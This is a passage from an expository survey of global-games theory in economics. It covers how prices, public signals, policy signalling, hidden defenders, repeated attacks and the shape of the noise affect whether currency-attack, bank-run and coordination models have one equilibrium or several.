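The table compares a price with ρq = 5 to public news whose noise stays at 0.3.

| Private noise σ | σ/τ² with public news | Noise in the price τ | σ/τ² with the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 (several equilibria) | 0.80 | 0.6 (one) |
| 0.3 | 3.3 (several) | 0.45 | 1.5 (one) |
| 0.2 | 2.2 (one) | 0.20 | 5.0 (several) |
| 0.1 | 1.1 (one) | 0.05 | 40 (several) |

More accurate private signals lead to one equilibrium when public news has a fixed accuracy, but to several when people learn from the price. If people had both the news and the price, every row would have several equilibria.

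When t = 0.5, the price is 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the regime falls only if θ is below about 0.01 in one equilibrium, and at any θ up to about 0.99 in another. With the same t and σ, there are several equilibria at prices between about 0.36 and 0.64. Reducing σ to 0.1 widens this range to between 0.07 and 0.93. As either σ or q approaches 0, every regime with θ between 0 and 1 can survive in one equilibrium and fall in another, just as under common knowledge.

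Better private information can make outcomes more erratic even while there is only one equilibrium. With t = 0.5, the critical state depends on the supply of the asset according to

θ* = Φ(ε/(ρqσ)).

If supply is one standard deviation above its average, the price falls and people attack more, although θ has not changed. With ρq = 5, the critical state rises from 0.5 to 0.69 when σ is 0.4, and to 0.75 when σ is 0.3. By contrast, errors in public news of fixed accuracy matter less as private signals improve.

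### When the attack affects the price

An asset's value may also depend on the attack, as with a forward contract on a currency that speculators might bring down. In a second version of the model, the asset pays more when fewer people attack. The price's noise is then τ = ρqσ, which shrinks only in proportion to σ. That is still faster than the bound allows, so there are again several equilibria when ρ²q²σ is below about 0.4.

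In this version, there is only one equilibrium strategy at any given price, but the market can clear at several prices. A higher price normally reduces demand. Here it also discourages people from attacking, which raises the asset's payoff. If this second effect is strong enough, demand increases with the price over some range and can equal supply at three prices. The attack is smallest at the highest of these prices and largest at the lowest.

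In *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, Tsyvinski, Mukherji and Hellwig (2006) model a currency attack through a market in which traders with different private information determine the domestic interest rate. That rate affects both how traders divide their money between assets and whether the central bank devalues, and this double role produces several equilibria. For example, traders who fear a devaluation demand a higher interest rate, and if high rates make the central bank devalue, their fear can prove justified. Except in special cases, there are still several equilibria after noisy private signals are added.

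Several equilibria therefore arise under different conditions in the two papers. In Angeletos and Werning's first version, the price must be accurate enough to help people predict one another's actions, and the asset has no other connection with the attack. In the model of Tsyvinski and colleagues, the interest rate must affect both the market and the devaluation. They conclude that the uniqueness results of global games do not apply to market-based models of currency crises.

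That conclusion is too broad, because Angeletos and Werning found a market that still has only one equilibrium when private signals are precise enough. Suppose the asset pays θ plus an unpredictable amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. This risk makes traders cautious however well they know θ, so the price's noise can't fall below ρq × 0.1², or 0.05 when ρq is 5. There are several equilibria when σ is 0.1, but only one when σ is 0.005. The extra risk does not preserve uniqueness if the payoff depends on the attack, because the payoff then becomes more sensitive to θ as private signals improve.

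Whether a real market restores multiple equilibria thus depends on how closely its assets track the fundamentals that matter for the attack and how much trading happens for unrelated reasons. Prices do not always undo the global-game argument, but Atkeson was right that a modeller can't ignore them.

### Seeing what others do and know

People can also learn from one another without a market. A depositor may see a queue outside the bank on television, and a protester can see the size of the crowd. Angeletos and Werning model this by replacing the price with a noisy public signal of the share of people who attack. If the signal is Φ⁻¹ of that share plus an error of standard deviation q, it is as informative as a direct signal of θ with an error of standard deviation qσ. More precise private signals (smaller σ) tie people's actions more closely to θ, so those actions reveal more about it.

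The set-up is odd because people respond to a signal of what everyone is doing at that moment. Angeletos and Werning intend it as shorthand for a situation in which people can revise their decisions. They found similar results when some people act early and the rest see a noisy public signal of what the early group did. It matters that everyone sees the same signal. In an investment game studied by Amil Dasgupta, each player gets a private signal of others' actions, so the signals give players no shared basis for coordination.

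In the simplest case, nobody observes anyone else's actions. Instead, N randomly chosen people go on a talk show and tell the audience their private signals. The average of these signals has noise σ/√N, so there are several equilibria whenever σ is below about 0.4 × N. If σ is below about 0.4, a single guest is enough to produce several equilibria, even though the guest knows no more than anyone in the audience.

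| Source of public information | Its noise τ | Several equilibria when |
|---|---|---|
| News of fixed accuracy | τ | σ > 2.5τ² |
| Price of an asset that pays θ | ρqσ² | ρ²q²σ³ < 0.4 |
| Price of an asset whose payoff depends on the attack | ρqσ | ρ²q²σ < 0.4 |
| Noisy public signal of how many attack | qσ | q²σ < 0.4 |
| N private signals made public | σ/√N | σ < 0.4N |

In every row except the first, there are several equilibria when σ is small enough. Private noise therefore selects one equilibrium only if private signals stay private, or if something other than private noise limits what the public can learn from them. (Players may also choose how much information to acquire; see "Is uniqueness a product of the kind of uncertainty assumed?".)

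### A leader whose choice others can see

Seeing another player's action can also improve the outcome instead of restoring several equilibria. Suppose Ann and Bob play the investment game with private signals, but Ann moves first and can't change her mind, and Bob sees her choice before making his.

If Ann has invested, Bob knows that investing will pay him θ, so he invests whenever he expects θ to be above 0. Ann foresees this, so she worries about Bob staying out only when her own signal is close to 0. With σ = 0.1, she invests at signals above about 0.07, compared with 0.5 when they move at the same time. Bob then follows her if his own signal is above about −0.13, because he can infer from her investment that her signal was above her cutoff. With σ = 0.01, Ann's cutoff falls to about 0.013.

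As the noise vanishes, both players invest whenever θ is above 0, which is the efficient outcome. Ann's decision is more credible than cheap talk because she has put her own money at risk.

The result depends on Ann having a single follower. With many followers, each would know that Ann had invested but would still have to guess what the other followers would do. The outcome is also efficient only for the players. If Ann and Bob were speculators attacking a currency, a visible leader would help them break pegs that might otherwise have survived. (For large traders whose actions others can't see, see "Does the shape of the noise decide the outcome in larger games?".)

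### Policy traps

An authority can try to discourage an attack by making it more costly. For example, a central bank can raise interest rates so that speculators pay more to borrow its currency. In the basic regime-change game, more regimes survive when the cost of attacking is higher. But that result takes the cost as given, and speculators may ask why the bank raised it.

In *Signaling in a Global Game*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006) let an authority that knows θ choose the cost of attacking. The authority's payoff is θ minus the share of attackers if it keeps the regime and zero if it gives the regime up, minus the cost of any intervention in either case. Everyone sees the policy, and each agent then uses it and a private signal of θ to decide whether to attack.

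Suppose attacking costs 0.2 when the authority does not intervene, and private signals are accurate to within 0.1. There is always an equilibrium in which people ignore the policy. They attack if their signals are below 0.86, as they would if the authority could not intervene, and the regime falls at any θ up to 0.8. The authority never intervenes, because doing so would not change what anyone does.

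There are also equilibria in which intervention works. Suppose people expect a threatened authority to adopt a policy that costs it 0.3:

1. An authority with θ below 0.3 does not adopt the policy, because the regime is worth less to it than the policy costs.
2. A strong authority does not adopt it either, because it faces an attack that would cost it less than 0.3.
3. Anyone who sees the policy therefore concludes that θ is in between. Everyone expects the regime to survive, so nobody attacks.
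4. Anyone who does not see the policy concludes that the authority is either weak or strong, and attacks if their signal is below 0.385.

With these strategies, the authority intervenes when θ is between 0.3 and 0.425. At 0.425, 30% of people would attack without intervention, so the authority is indifferent between intervening and doing nothing. The regime falls only if θ is below 0.3.

People could just as well expect a policy that costs 0.6. The same calculation then gives different numbers.

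| What people expect | Authority intervenes when θ is | Without intervention, people attack at signals below | Regime falls when θ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Never | 0.86 | Up to 0.8 |
| A policy that costs 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.425 | 0.385 | Below 0.3 |
| A policy that costs 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.65 | 0.67 | Below 0.6 |

Every policy that costs the authority up to 0.8 has an equilibrium of this kind. Angeletos and colleagues call the result a policy trap, because the market's expectations determine what the authority has to do. An authority with θ = 0.5 is safe without doing anything if people expect a policy that costs 0.3. If they expect one that costs 0.6, everyone attacks unless the authority adopts that policy, which would cost more than the regime is worth to it. The policy that costs 0.3 would not reassure anyone, so the authority gives up the regime.

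The trap persists even when private signals become more accurate. As the noise vanishes, the range of θ at which the authority intervenes shrinks to a point, but any regime with θ between 0 and 0.8 may still either survive or fall. This result requires both signalling and coordination. If the authority had to set its policy before it learned θ, the policy would reveal nothing about θ and there would be one equilibrium. If the authority faced a single large speculator, that speculator would not need to guess how others interpreted the policy. With very accurate information, the regime would then fall at any θ below 1.

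Angeletos and colleagues show that several equilibria remain even if each person sees the authority's policy with a small private error. In equilibrium, the authority chooses one of only two policies, so people can still tell them apart. Several equilibria can exist even when the errors can be arbitrarily large and nobody can be certain which policy the authority chose. People who see signs of a strong policy still think that others have probably seen them too.

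The price in Angeletos and Werning's models is equally informative in every equilibrium, whereas what people can infer from a policy depends on the equilibrium, and they may learn nothing from it.

### Who gains from a more expensive defence?

Lukyanov's 2025 study of the welfare effects of policy signalling compares the equilibria in which intervention works. In this study, whether an authority is better off when people expect a more aggressive policy depends on how accurate private signals are.

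If people expect a more expensive policy, an authority that intervenes is always worse off, because it pays more for the same result of no attack. The effect on a stronger authority, which does not intervene, is less obvious. More of the weak authorities will decline to adopt the policy, which makes inaction look more like a sign of weakness. But if private signals are very noisy, more of the strong authorities will decline too, which makes inaction look more like a sign of strength.

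The second effect is larger only if private signals have errors of up to more than

(1 − t)/(2t),

where t is the cost of attacking without intervention. When t is 0.2, this is 2, so the errors would have to be up to twice the width of the whole range of states in which an attack could matter. With signals accurate to within 0.1, as in the example, a more expensive policy never helps any authority. Moving from the policy that costs 0.3 to the one that costs 0.6 raises the cutoff for attacking an inactive authority from 0.385 to 0.67.

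Lukyanov connects the result with authoritarian governments whose heavy policing reveals that they are afraid, and so encourages protest. The model's equilibria do not show this effect, because nobody attacks an authority that adopts the expected policy. The harm comes from the expense of the policy and from what people infer about authorities that do not adopt it.

### A defence that nobody sees

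Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, prove that a hidden defence can prevent a global game from having a single equilibrium, even though it conveys no information. They add one large investor who wants a currency peg to survive. The investor has a private signal of θ and can pay to cancel out part of the attack, but must decide at the same time as the speculators, who don't see the decision.

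The investor defends the peg only at intermediate signals, because a defence can't save a peg that is too weak and isn't needed for one that is strong enough. The range of states in which the defence determines whether the peg survives depends on how aggressive the speculators are.

Cautious and aggressive behaviour by speculators can each sustain itself. If speculators attack only at very low signals, the investor's help is decisive in a wide range of states. The investor therefore defends the peg more often, which gives speculators a reason to be cautious. If speculators are more aggressive, the range is narrower and defending the peg may no longer be worth the cost, so speculators have less reason to fear a defence.

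In Lukyanov and Yosifov's main example, attacking costs 0.919, a successful attack gains 1, and the investor can cancel out an attack by up to 80% of the speculators. Defending the peg costs the investor 0.71 of what the peg's survival is worth. The example has exactly three equilibria in which all speculators use the same cutoff.

| Speculators attack at signals below | Investor defends at signals between | Peg falls without a defence at θ up to | Peg falls despite a defence at θ up to |
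|---|---|---|---|
| −0.94 | −0.49 and −0.13 | 0.004 | −0.62 |
| −0.56 | −0.24 and −0.16 | 0.044 | −0.44 |
| −0.41 | Never | 0.081 | −0.36 |

The proof uses a computer to put strict bounds on every rounding error, so it does not rest on approximate solutions. It also shows that three equilibria remain after small changes in the accuracy of the signals, the costs or the size of the defence. This pattern requires the cost of defending the peg to be between about 0.68 and 0.93. Above that range, the investor never acts and there is one equilibrium.

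The example also has a lot of noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 for the speculators' errors and about 0.22 for the investor's. The proof does not cover the limit as these shrink to zero. The example therefore shows that a hidden defender can make the usual argument for uniqueness fail, but not that this is common.

A large player who acts in secret does not always have this effect. Lukyanov and Yosifov contrast their result with a 2004 model by Giancarlo Corsetti and colleagues, in which a large trader secretly joins the attack. That trader attacks at low signals, as the small traders do, and there is only one equilibrium. They also cite Ole Jann and Christoph Schottmüller, who found a unique equilibrium when investment in defence is secret and there are enough potential attackers. The difficulty in Lukyanov and Yosifov's model arises because the defender acts only in the middle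 of the range.

### What people learn when a regime survives

Speculators who fail to break a peg learn that it was strong enough to survive their attack, and they can try again. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan model this in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, an early version of their 2007 paper on dynamic global games. They let people attack repeatedly and gather information over time, and find that there may be several equilibria even if the signals are accurate enough to guarantee a single one in a game played once.

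The basic regime-change game shows why. Suppose attacking costs 0.4 and private signals are accurate to within 0.1. A first attack brings down any regime with θ up to 0.6, so if the regime survives, everyone knows that θ is above 0.6. If the cost stays the same, there is no second attack. A second attack that toppled regimes up to some higher level u would have to be worthwhile for a person whose signal is exactly at the cutoff for attacking. That person would see at most a 1 − u chance of success, which is below the required 40% because u is above 0.6.

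Now suppose the cost of attacking drops to 0.2. If there had been no earlier attack, there would be one equilibrium, in which the regime falls at any θ up to 0.8. After the failed attack, there are three equilibria. In one, the regime falls at any θ up to 0.8. In another, it falls only at θ up to about 0.63. In the third, nobody attacks.

The calm equilibrium exists because the regime's survival has removed one of the dominance regions. Once everyone knows that θ is above 0.6, they also know the regime will survive if nobody attacks. A person who expects the others to stay calm therefore has no reason to attack, however low their signal.

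A new attack also requires precise enough private information. If signals were accurate only to within 0.6, calm would be the only equilibrium even at the lower cost, because people's own signals would be too vague to outweigh the news that the regime had survived. As they learn more, another attack becomes possible, though not certain. If it fails, everyone knows that θ is above 0.8, and calm returns until the cost of attacking falls or the fundamentals get worse. Periods of calm and attack can therefore alternate even while θ stays the same.

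This changes the earlier account of timing, in which speculators attack a peg with slowly weakening fundamentals as soon as it reaches the critical state. If they remember that the peg has survived, they may hold off for some time after it reaches that state, and the model does not determine how long.

People may learn even more than whether the regime survived. Hélène Rey, who also discussed Morris and Shin's paper, pointed out that depositors who saw exactly how many people had withdrawn could work out the bank's return. If returns change slowly, the next round's return would then be close to common knowledge. She concluded that a dynamic model can have a single equilibrium only if public information stays sufficiently vague.

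### What an observer can still predict

Some outcomes can be ruled out even when a game has several equilibria. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, look for predictions that hold in every equilibrium of a broad class of games in which an authority's policy reveals information. They repeatedly eliminate strategies that could not be part of any equilibrium. The process is similar to the one in the investment game, but they have to narrow down the authority's policy as well as the attackers' choices.

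The result is a set of predictions for an economist who can observe the fundamentals, the policy and the outcome, but does not know which equilibrium people are playing:

- A weaker regime is at least as likely to fall as a stronger one.
- The authority intervenes only if the regime is neither very weak nor very strong.
- Intervention becomes rarer as private signals become more accurate, and its probability approaches zero as the noise vanishes.
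- If the authority could commit to a policy before learning θ, it could ensure a single equilibrium. It would prefer this only if it expected to be strong, because a weak authority is always better off with the option to intervene.

Suppose people are equally likely to play each of the three equilibria in the table of policy traps. A regime with θ = 0.2 always falls. At 0.5 it falls two thirds of the time, at 0.7 one third of the time, and at 0.9 never. Other probabilities would change the figures for 0.5 and 0.7, but the chance of collapse would never rise with θ. When θ is common knowledge, it could rise, because a regime at 0.9 might fall while one at 0.2 survived.

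Angeletos and Pavan argue that unpredictable shifts between equilibria can also explain why crises do not follow exactly from fundamentals. In a model with one equilibrium, an economist has to attribute the variation that fundamentals don't explain to errors in the data or to factors outside the theory. A model with several equilibria predicts that some of this variation will occur.

These predictions assume that authorities with weaker regimes do not care more about saving them. But as Angeletos and colleagues acknowledge, the countries with the weakest fundamentals may be the ones that would suffer most if their currency or banks collapsed. The model would still have several equilibria in that case, but an observer could no longer rely on the same pattern of intervention.

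Outcomes are harder to predict when prices reveal information. In Angeletos and Werning's main model, regimes with θ below 0 always fall and those with θ above 1 always survive, but when the noise is very small, any regime in between can fall or survive. Whether a regime survives repeated attacks is easier to predict. In the example above, where attacking costs 0.2, a regime with θ below 0.6 falls in the first attack, and one with θ above 0.8 survives however often people attack. Only the fate of regimes in between depends on whether, and when, people expect one another to attack again.

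## Does the shape of the noise decide the outcome in larger games?

For games with two players and two actions, van Damme and Carlsson proved two properties. The first, limit uniqueness, means that only one way of playing survives as the noise vanishes. The second, noise independence, means that the same one survives whatever the distribution of the noise. In larger games, limit uniqueness often holds without noise independence. The model then still predicts one outcome, but an economist can't work out which without knowing how people's errors are distributed, even if those errors are too small to measure.

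### A theorem for many players and many actions

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2001), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended limit uniqueness to any finite number of players who choose from ordered actions, such as how much to invest. Each player's signal is θ plus a small bounded error. They make four main assumptions:

- **Strategic complementarities.** Moving to a higher action never becomes less attractive when others choose higher actions.
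- **Dominance regions.** Everyone's lowest action is dominant when θ is low enough, and everyone's highest action is dominant when θ is high enough.
- **State monotonicity.** The gain from moving to a higher action rises with θ, at no less than some fixed rate.
- **Continuity.** Payoffs don't jump as θ changes.

As the errors shrink to zero, iterated elimination then leaves each player with one strategy, except at the signals where the player switches actions. Higher signals never lead to lower actions. At almost every θ, the players end up in a Nash equilibrium of the game with that θ.

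The proof begins with a simpler game, in which the prior is flat and each player's payoff depends on their own signal instead of on θ. Elimination leaves a boldest and a most cautious equilibrium, each a list of cutoffs at which players move up to a higher action. Suppose the two lists differ, and the largest difference is in Ann's cutoff for moving to her top action, which is 0.5 in the boldest equilibrium and 0.7 in the most cautious one.

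Each of Bob's cutoffs differs by at most 0.2 between the two equilibria. His cutoffs, relative to Ann's signal, are therefore at least as high when she sees 0.5 in the bold equilibrium as when she sees 0.7 in the cautious one. With a flat prior, her beliefs about the gap between their signals are the same in both cases, as in the two-action proof from Oyama's slides. So she expects no more from Bob at 0.5 than at 0.7, and her payoff from the top action is worse. She can't be indifferent in both cases, so the two equilibria must be the same.

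The second step returns to the original game. When the errors are small, a signal narrows θ to a short interval. Over that interval, any continuous prior is nearly flat and payoffs hardly change, so every equilibrium is close to the one found in the first step.

Regime-change games don't satisfy the last two assumptions, because payoffs jump at the point where an attack succeeds. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2009) showed that, apart from exceptional cases, the selection is still unique as long as a higher θ never makes a higher action less attractive.

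They also proved that the selection at a given θ depends only on the payoffs at that θ and on the noise distribution, so a modeller gets the same answer whether θ stands for a central bank's reserves or for the cost of attacking. To find the selection, we can hold the payoffs fixed, suppose that players with signals below zero must take the lowest action, and see how high the actions of players with higher signals can go. A reverse test starts from the highest action, and the two tests agree in almost every game.

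### Three players who see unequally well

The distribution of the noise can matter however small the errors are, because a player at a cutoff remains unsure how their own signal compares with the others'.

Morris and Shin give an example in which very unequal noise still makes no difference. Ann, Bob and Cat each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both others invest, θ − z if one does and θ − 1 if neither does. With z = 0.2, the Laplacian rule, which treats every number of other investors as equally likely, gives a cutoff of (0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.4.

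Now suppose that Ann's and Bob's errors are tiny compared with Cat's. Cat then expects Ann and Bob to act together, because they see almost the same thing. Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to invest or stay out, and she has to guess separately whether Cat's larger error has pushed her signal up or down. In equilibrium, Cat's cutoff is very slightly higher than theirs, which leads to these beliefs:

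| Player at the cutoff | Both others invest | One other invests | Neither invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann or Bob | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Cat | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Average of all three players | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Everyone is indifferent about investing when θ is 0.4, even though nobody holds the Laplacian belief. Ann's expected payoff from investing is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0, and Cat's is 0.4 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.

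The averages in the last row are equal under any noise. This follows from ranking the players by how far their signals exceed their own cutoffs. Exactly one player holds each of the three ranks, and a player at the cutoff expects everyone ranked higher to invest. If all players have the same payoffs and care only about how many others invest, adding up their indifference conditions gives the Laplacian condition. Symmetric two-action games are therefore noise independent for any number of players.

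### The minimum-effort game

The same ranking solves a game that Bryant introduced in 1983. Each team member chooses an effort level, and the team's output depends on the lowest level chosen. A member therefore benefits from raising effort by one step only if all the others do so too.

When a member is at the cutoff for this step, all the others take it only if that member ranks last. Exactly one member ranks last, so the members' chances of ranking last add up to 1. To take the step, each member needs a chance at least equal to the step's cost divided by its benefit. Basteck and colleagues conclude that the team takes the step if these ratios add up to less than 1. Three members with ratios of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 all take it, but if the last ratio rises to 0.3, none of them does. In a team of ten identical members, the cost must be below a tenth of the benefit.

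If each further step is less worthwhile than the one before, the team stops at the last step that passes this test, whatever the noise distribution. Carlsson and Ganslandt (1998), in *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, also found unique solutions to symmetric versions of the game, but they added small errors to players' actions instead of to what players know.

### Three actions and four

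Symmetric games with two players and three actions are noise independent too. Morris and Shin's survey contains this one:

| A player's payoff | Other chooses Low | Other chooses Middle | Other chooses High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| High | −3 | 0 | 2 |

The game has an equilibrium in which both players choose Low, one in which both choose Middle and one in which both choose High. The global game selects Low. If Middle were not available, it would select High, because a player who thought the other equally likely to choose Low or High would expect −1 from Low and −0.5 from High.

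To see why, consider whether players who choose Low at low signals could move up to High as their signals rise. They would need one cutoff for moving up to Middle and a higher one for moving up to High. Suppose the players' errors have the same distribution, and let q be the probability a player at the lower cutoff assigns to the other player's signal being above the upper cutoff. The player at the lower cutoff expects the other to choose Low with probability 1/2, Middle with probability 1/2 − q and High with probability q, so moving up to Middle changes the expected payoff by 5q − 1.5. A player at the upper cutoff expects the other to choose High with probability 1/2 and Low with probability q, so moving up to High changes the expected payoff by 0.5 − 2q.

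Moving up to High requires q to be at least 0.3 and at most 0.25, which is impossible. Moving down from High to Low requires both gains to be negative, which they are when q is between 0.25 and 0.3. Under any noise distribution, some distance between the two cutoffs gives such a q, so the selection is always Low.

A fourth action adds a third cutoff. The distance between the first and third cutoffs is the sum of the other two distances, so the players' beliefs can no longer adjust freely. Suppose the cutoffs are equally spaced, and a player thinks there is a 30% chance that the other's signal is more than one space higher than their own. The chance that it is more than two spaces higher is about 15% if the errors are normal, but 18% if they follow an exponential distribution. Because of such differences, the shape of the noise can decide which equilibrium survives, as it does in a symmetric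 four-action game found by Frankel and colleagues.

### When it matters who invests

Carlsson found an example with three players and two actions in 1989. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023), in *Global Game Selections in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, analyse another, in which each player's return depends on who else invests. Suppose three people sit around a table and each can invest at a cost of c. The return is 0 for someone who invests alone, 1 if only the person on their left also invests, 4 if only the person on their right does, and 5 if both do. If c is between 0 and 5, there is an equilibrium in which all three invest and another in which nobody does.

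If the three players are ranked from highest signal error to lowest and each is equally likely to come first, a player at the cutoff has an equal chance of ranking first, second or third. That player's expected return is 0 if they rank first and 5 if they rank third. If they rank second, it depends on whether the first-ranked player is on their right or their left, and therefore on how the errors are correlated.

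| Who comes second | Expected return at the cutoff | All invest if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| Always the person to the left of the first | (0 + 4 + 5)/3 | 3 |
| Either neighbour, with equal chances | (0 + 2.5 + 5)/3 | 2.5 |
| Always the person to the right of the first | (0 + 1 + 5)/3 | 2 |

Independent errors from the same distribution correspond to the middle row. If c is below 2, everyone invests under any noise, and if c is above 3, nobody does. When c is between 2 and 3, the outcome depends on the noise, however small the noise is.

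### One large trader

Noise dependence also affects the economics of currency attacks. During the Asian crisis of 1997, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir, argued publicly with the financier George Soros over the role of large traders. An official study group later could not agree on whether such traders had been pivotal.

*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) adds a large trader to the basic regime-change game, where attacking costs t and a successful attack gains 1. This trader controls a share λ of the funds available for an attack, and many small traders control the rest. They all choose at the same time, after seeing private signals. The equilibrium is always unique, but its limit depends on how precise the large trader's signal is relative to those of the small traders.

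The table gives the highest θ at which the peg falls when t is 0.4 and all signals are nearly exact.

| Large trader's share λ | Large trader far better informed | Large trader far worse informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

If the large trader is far better informed, small traders can count on that trader to attack whenever the attack would succeed. A small trader at the cutoff needs a 40% chance that θ is below the critical state, so 60% of small traders attack at the critical state. Adding the large trader's 0.3 gives a total attack of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 at that state.

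If the large trader is far worse informed than the small traders, they can't use their own signals to predict what that trader will do. At the critical state, the large trader attacks with probability 60%. With λ = 0.3 and θ = 0.6, a small trader at the cutoff sees a 14% chance that the small traders will succeed alone and a 43% chance that the outcome depends on the large trader. The chance of success is therefore 14% + 0.6 × 43% = 40%, just enough to cover the cost of attacking. As a result, the large trader has no effect on which pegs fall, despite controlling 30% of the funds.

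Corsetti and colleagues prove that in the limit the peg always falls in more states as the large trader's relative precision improves. They also find that the large trader has much more influence when it moves first and the others can see what it does. Whether a hedge fund makes a currency more fragile therefore depends on its size, how well informed it is, and whether others can see its position.

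### Equilibria that survive any small doubt

Morris and Shin give a test for when the noise distribution is irrelevant, which is useful to an economist who doesn't know the distribution. The test is based on robustness to incomplete information, an idea that Kajii and Morris introduced in 1997. An equilibrium is robust if every game with almost certainly the same payoffs has an equilibrium in which players almost always play the original one. More exactly, for every δ > 0 there must be an ε > 0 such that every game whose payoffs are as given with probability at least 1 − ε has an equilibrium in which players play the original one with probability at least 1 − δ.

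This is very demanding because it allows any system of signals or messages, including chains like those in the e-mail game. Kajii and Morris constructed a game whose only Nash equilibrium is strict but not robust.

If a game has a robust equilibrium, the global game must select it under every noise distribution. When the noise is small, a player whose signal is close to some θ is nearly certain that the payoffs are close to those at θ, and that the other players are nearly certain of this too. If the game at θ has a robust equilibrium, the global game therefore has an equilibrium in which players almost always play it when their signals are near θ. Limit uniqueness rules out any other equilibrium. Morris and Shin give this argument as a heuristic, and Basteck and colleagues cite later work by Oury and Tercieux for a proof. However, some equilibria that are selected under every noise distribution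 are not robust.

Kajii and Morris found two sufficient conditions for robustness. One is that the equilibrium is the game's only correlated equilibrium, meaning the only outcome that a mediator could bring about with private recommendations that everyone wants to follow. The other generalises p-dominance. Each player is willing to join in only if the chance of the others playing their part is high enough. If the minimum chances the players require add up to no more than 1, the equilibrium is robust.

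### Potential functions

Another condition uses a potential function, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed in 1996. The function assigns each outcome a number, v, so that whenever one player alone changes action, v changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

In the two-player investment game, v can be 0 when nobody invests, θ − 1 when one player does and 2θ − 1 when both do. Joint investment has the highest v when θ is above 1/2, which is also when it is risk-dominant. Comparing v when everyone invests with v when nobody does gives the Laplacian rule in any two-action game where players have the same payoffs and care only about how many others invest.

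Takashi Ui proved that the outcome with the highest potential is robust. Suppose θ is 0.6, so that the potential v is 0.2 if both players invest, 0 if neither does and −0.4 if only one does. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that at least one player has different payoffs that make one action dominant. The strategies for players with ordinary payoffs that maximize the expected value of v form an equilibrium, because any deviation that benefited a player would also raise that expected value.

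If the ordinary players always invested, the expected v would be at least 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.194, so the strategies with the highest expected v must also reach at least 0.194. Their expected v is at most 0.2 times the probability that both players invest, so that probability must be at least 0.194 / 0.2 = 97%. The earlier formula for common p-belief gives the same figure.

Many games have no exact potential, so Frankel and colleagues use a weaker condition, a local potential, which replaces the equalities with inequalities and lets the modeller rescale each player's payoffs. If a game with strategic complementarities has a local potential, and moving to a higher action brings diminishing returns, the outcome with the highest local potential is noise independent. In the game with Low, Middle and High, that outcome is both players choosing Low.

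### Which games have one answer for every kind of noise

Basteck and colleagues list the sizes of game for which counting players and actions is enough. All these games have strategic complementarities.

| Game | Always noise independent? |
|---|---|
| Symmetric, two actions, any number of players | Yes |
| Symmetric, two players, three actions | Yes |
| Symmetric, two players, four actions | No |
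| Symmetric, three players, three actions | No |
| Two players, one of whom has only two actions | Yes |
| Asymmetric, two players, three actions each | No |
| Asymmetric, three players, two actions each | No |

A "no" means only that the shape of the noise affects which equilibrium is selected in some games of that size. We can often show that a particular game is noise-independent by splitting it into smaller games. With three actions, low, middle and high, this works if the smaller games between neighbouring actions are noise-independent and their results line up. Low is selected in the whole game if it is selected over middle and middle is selected over high, and high is selected if both results are reversed.

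Basteck and colleagues apply this method to three lenders who must decide whether to refinance a firm. A lender who refuses keeps 1. An unsecured loan pays 0 if neither of the others lends, 2/3 if only one does and 2 if both do. If these three cases are equally likely, the loan pays 8/9 on average, which is less than 1, so nobody lends.

Now the firm also offers lenders the option of a secured loan. Secured loans pay 2/3, 4/3 and 3/2 in the same three cases, or about 1.17 on average, so lenders prefer them to refusing. When lenders choose between the two kinds of loan, an unsecured loan pays 2/3 if both of the others choose secured loans and 2 if at least one chooses an unsecured loan, for an average of 1.56, compared with 1.44 for a secured loan. Both comparisons point towards unsecured lending, so under any noise the offer of collateral leads all three lenders to make unsecured loans, even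 though none of them takes the collateral.

Theorists now have a complete answer for two-action games. Morris and colleagues use a condition from information design called sequential obedience, which requires each player to be willing to invest even if only those earlier in a random order do. The errors in the signals determine this order. Some noise distribution selects a given outcome exactly when the players who invest satisfy a strict version of the condition and those who stay out satisfy its mirror image. For the players around the table, joint investment and joint inaction both pass when c is between 2 and 3.

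An outcome is selected under every noise distribution exactly when it maximises a monotone potential, a function that never overstates a player's incentive to move towards that outcome once the players' payoffs are rescaled. Oyama and Takahashi proved in 2020 that this condition is necessary in all but exceptional two-action games.

### When several payoffs are uncertain

All these results for larger games assume that a single number, θ, moves every payoff in a consistent direction. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, drops this assumption and lets two players see every entry of the payoff table with noise, as Carlsson and van Damme did for two actions. With more than two actions, even limit uniqueness can fail in this setting. Oury found the first example of such a failure in 2013, with noise in two dimensions.

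Veiel traces the failure to better-response cycles, in which players take turns switching to actions that raise their own payoffs and end up back at their original actions. His example has four actions for each player and a cycle of six moves. A game with such a cycle can't have a potential, because the potential would have to rise at every move and still end at its original value.

For games with strategic complementarities and diminishing returns, Veiel proves that limit uniqueness holds exactly when there is no relevant cycle. A cycle is relevant if players have no reason to leave the set of actions that contains it and don't need to be too sure of each other to keep choosing those actions. The result covers noise that is equally likely to disturb the payoffs in any direction and has the same distribution for both players. Within that class, the details of the noise don't affect which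 equilibrium survives.

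## Is uniqueness a product of the kind of uncertainty assumed?

In nearly all the models discussed so far, players receive noisy private signals about the same state. Other kinds of small uncertainty can preserve every equilibrium, or select one that the standard global game rules out. The case for a unique prediction therefore depends on whether this kind of uncertainty is realistic.

### Independent shocks

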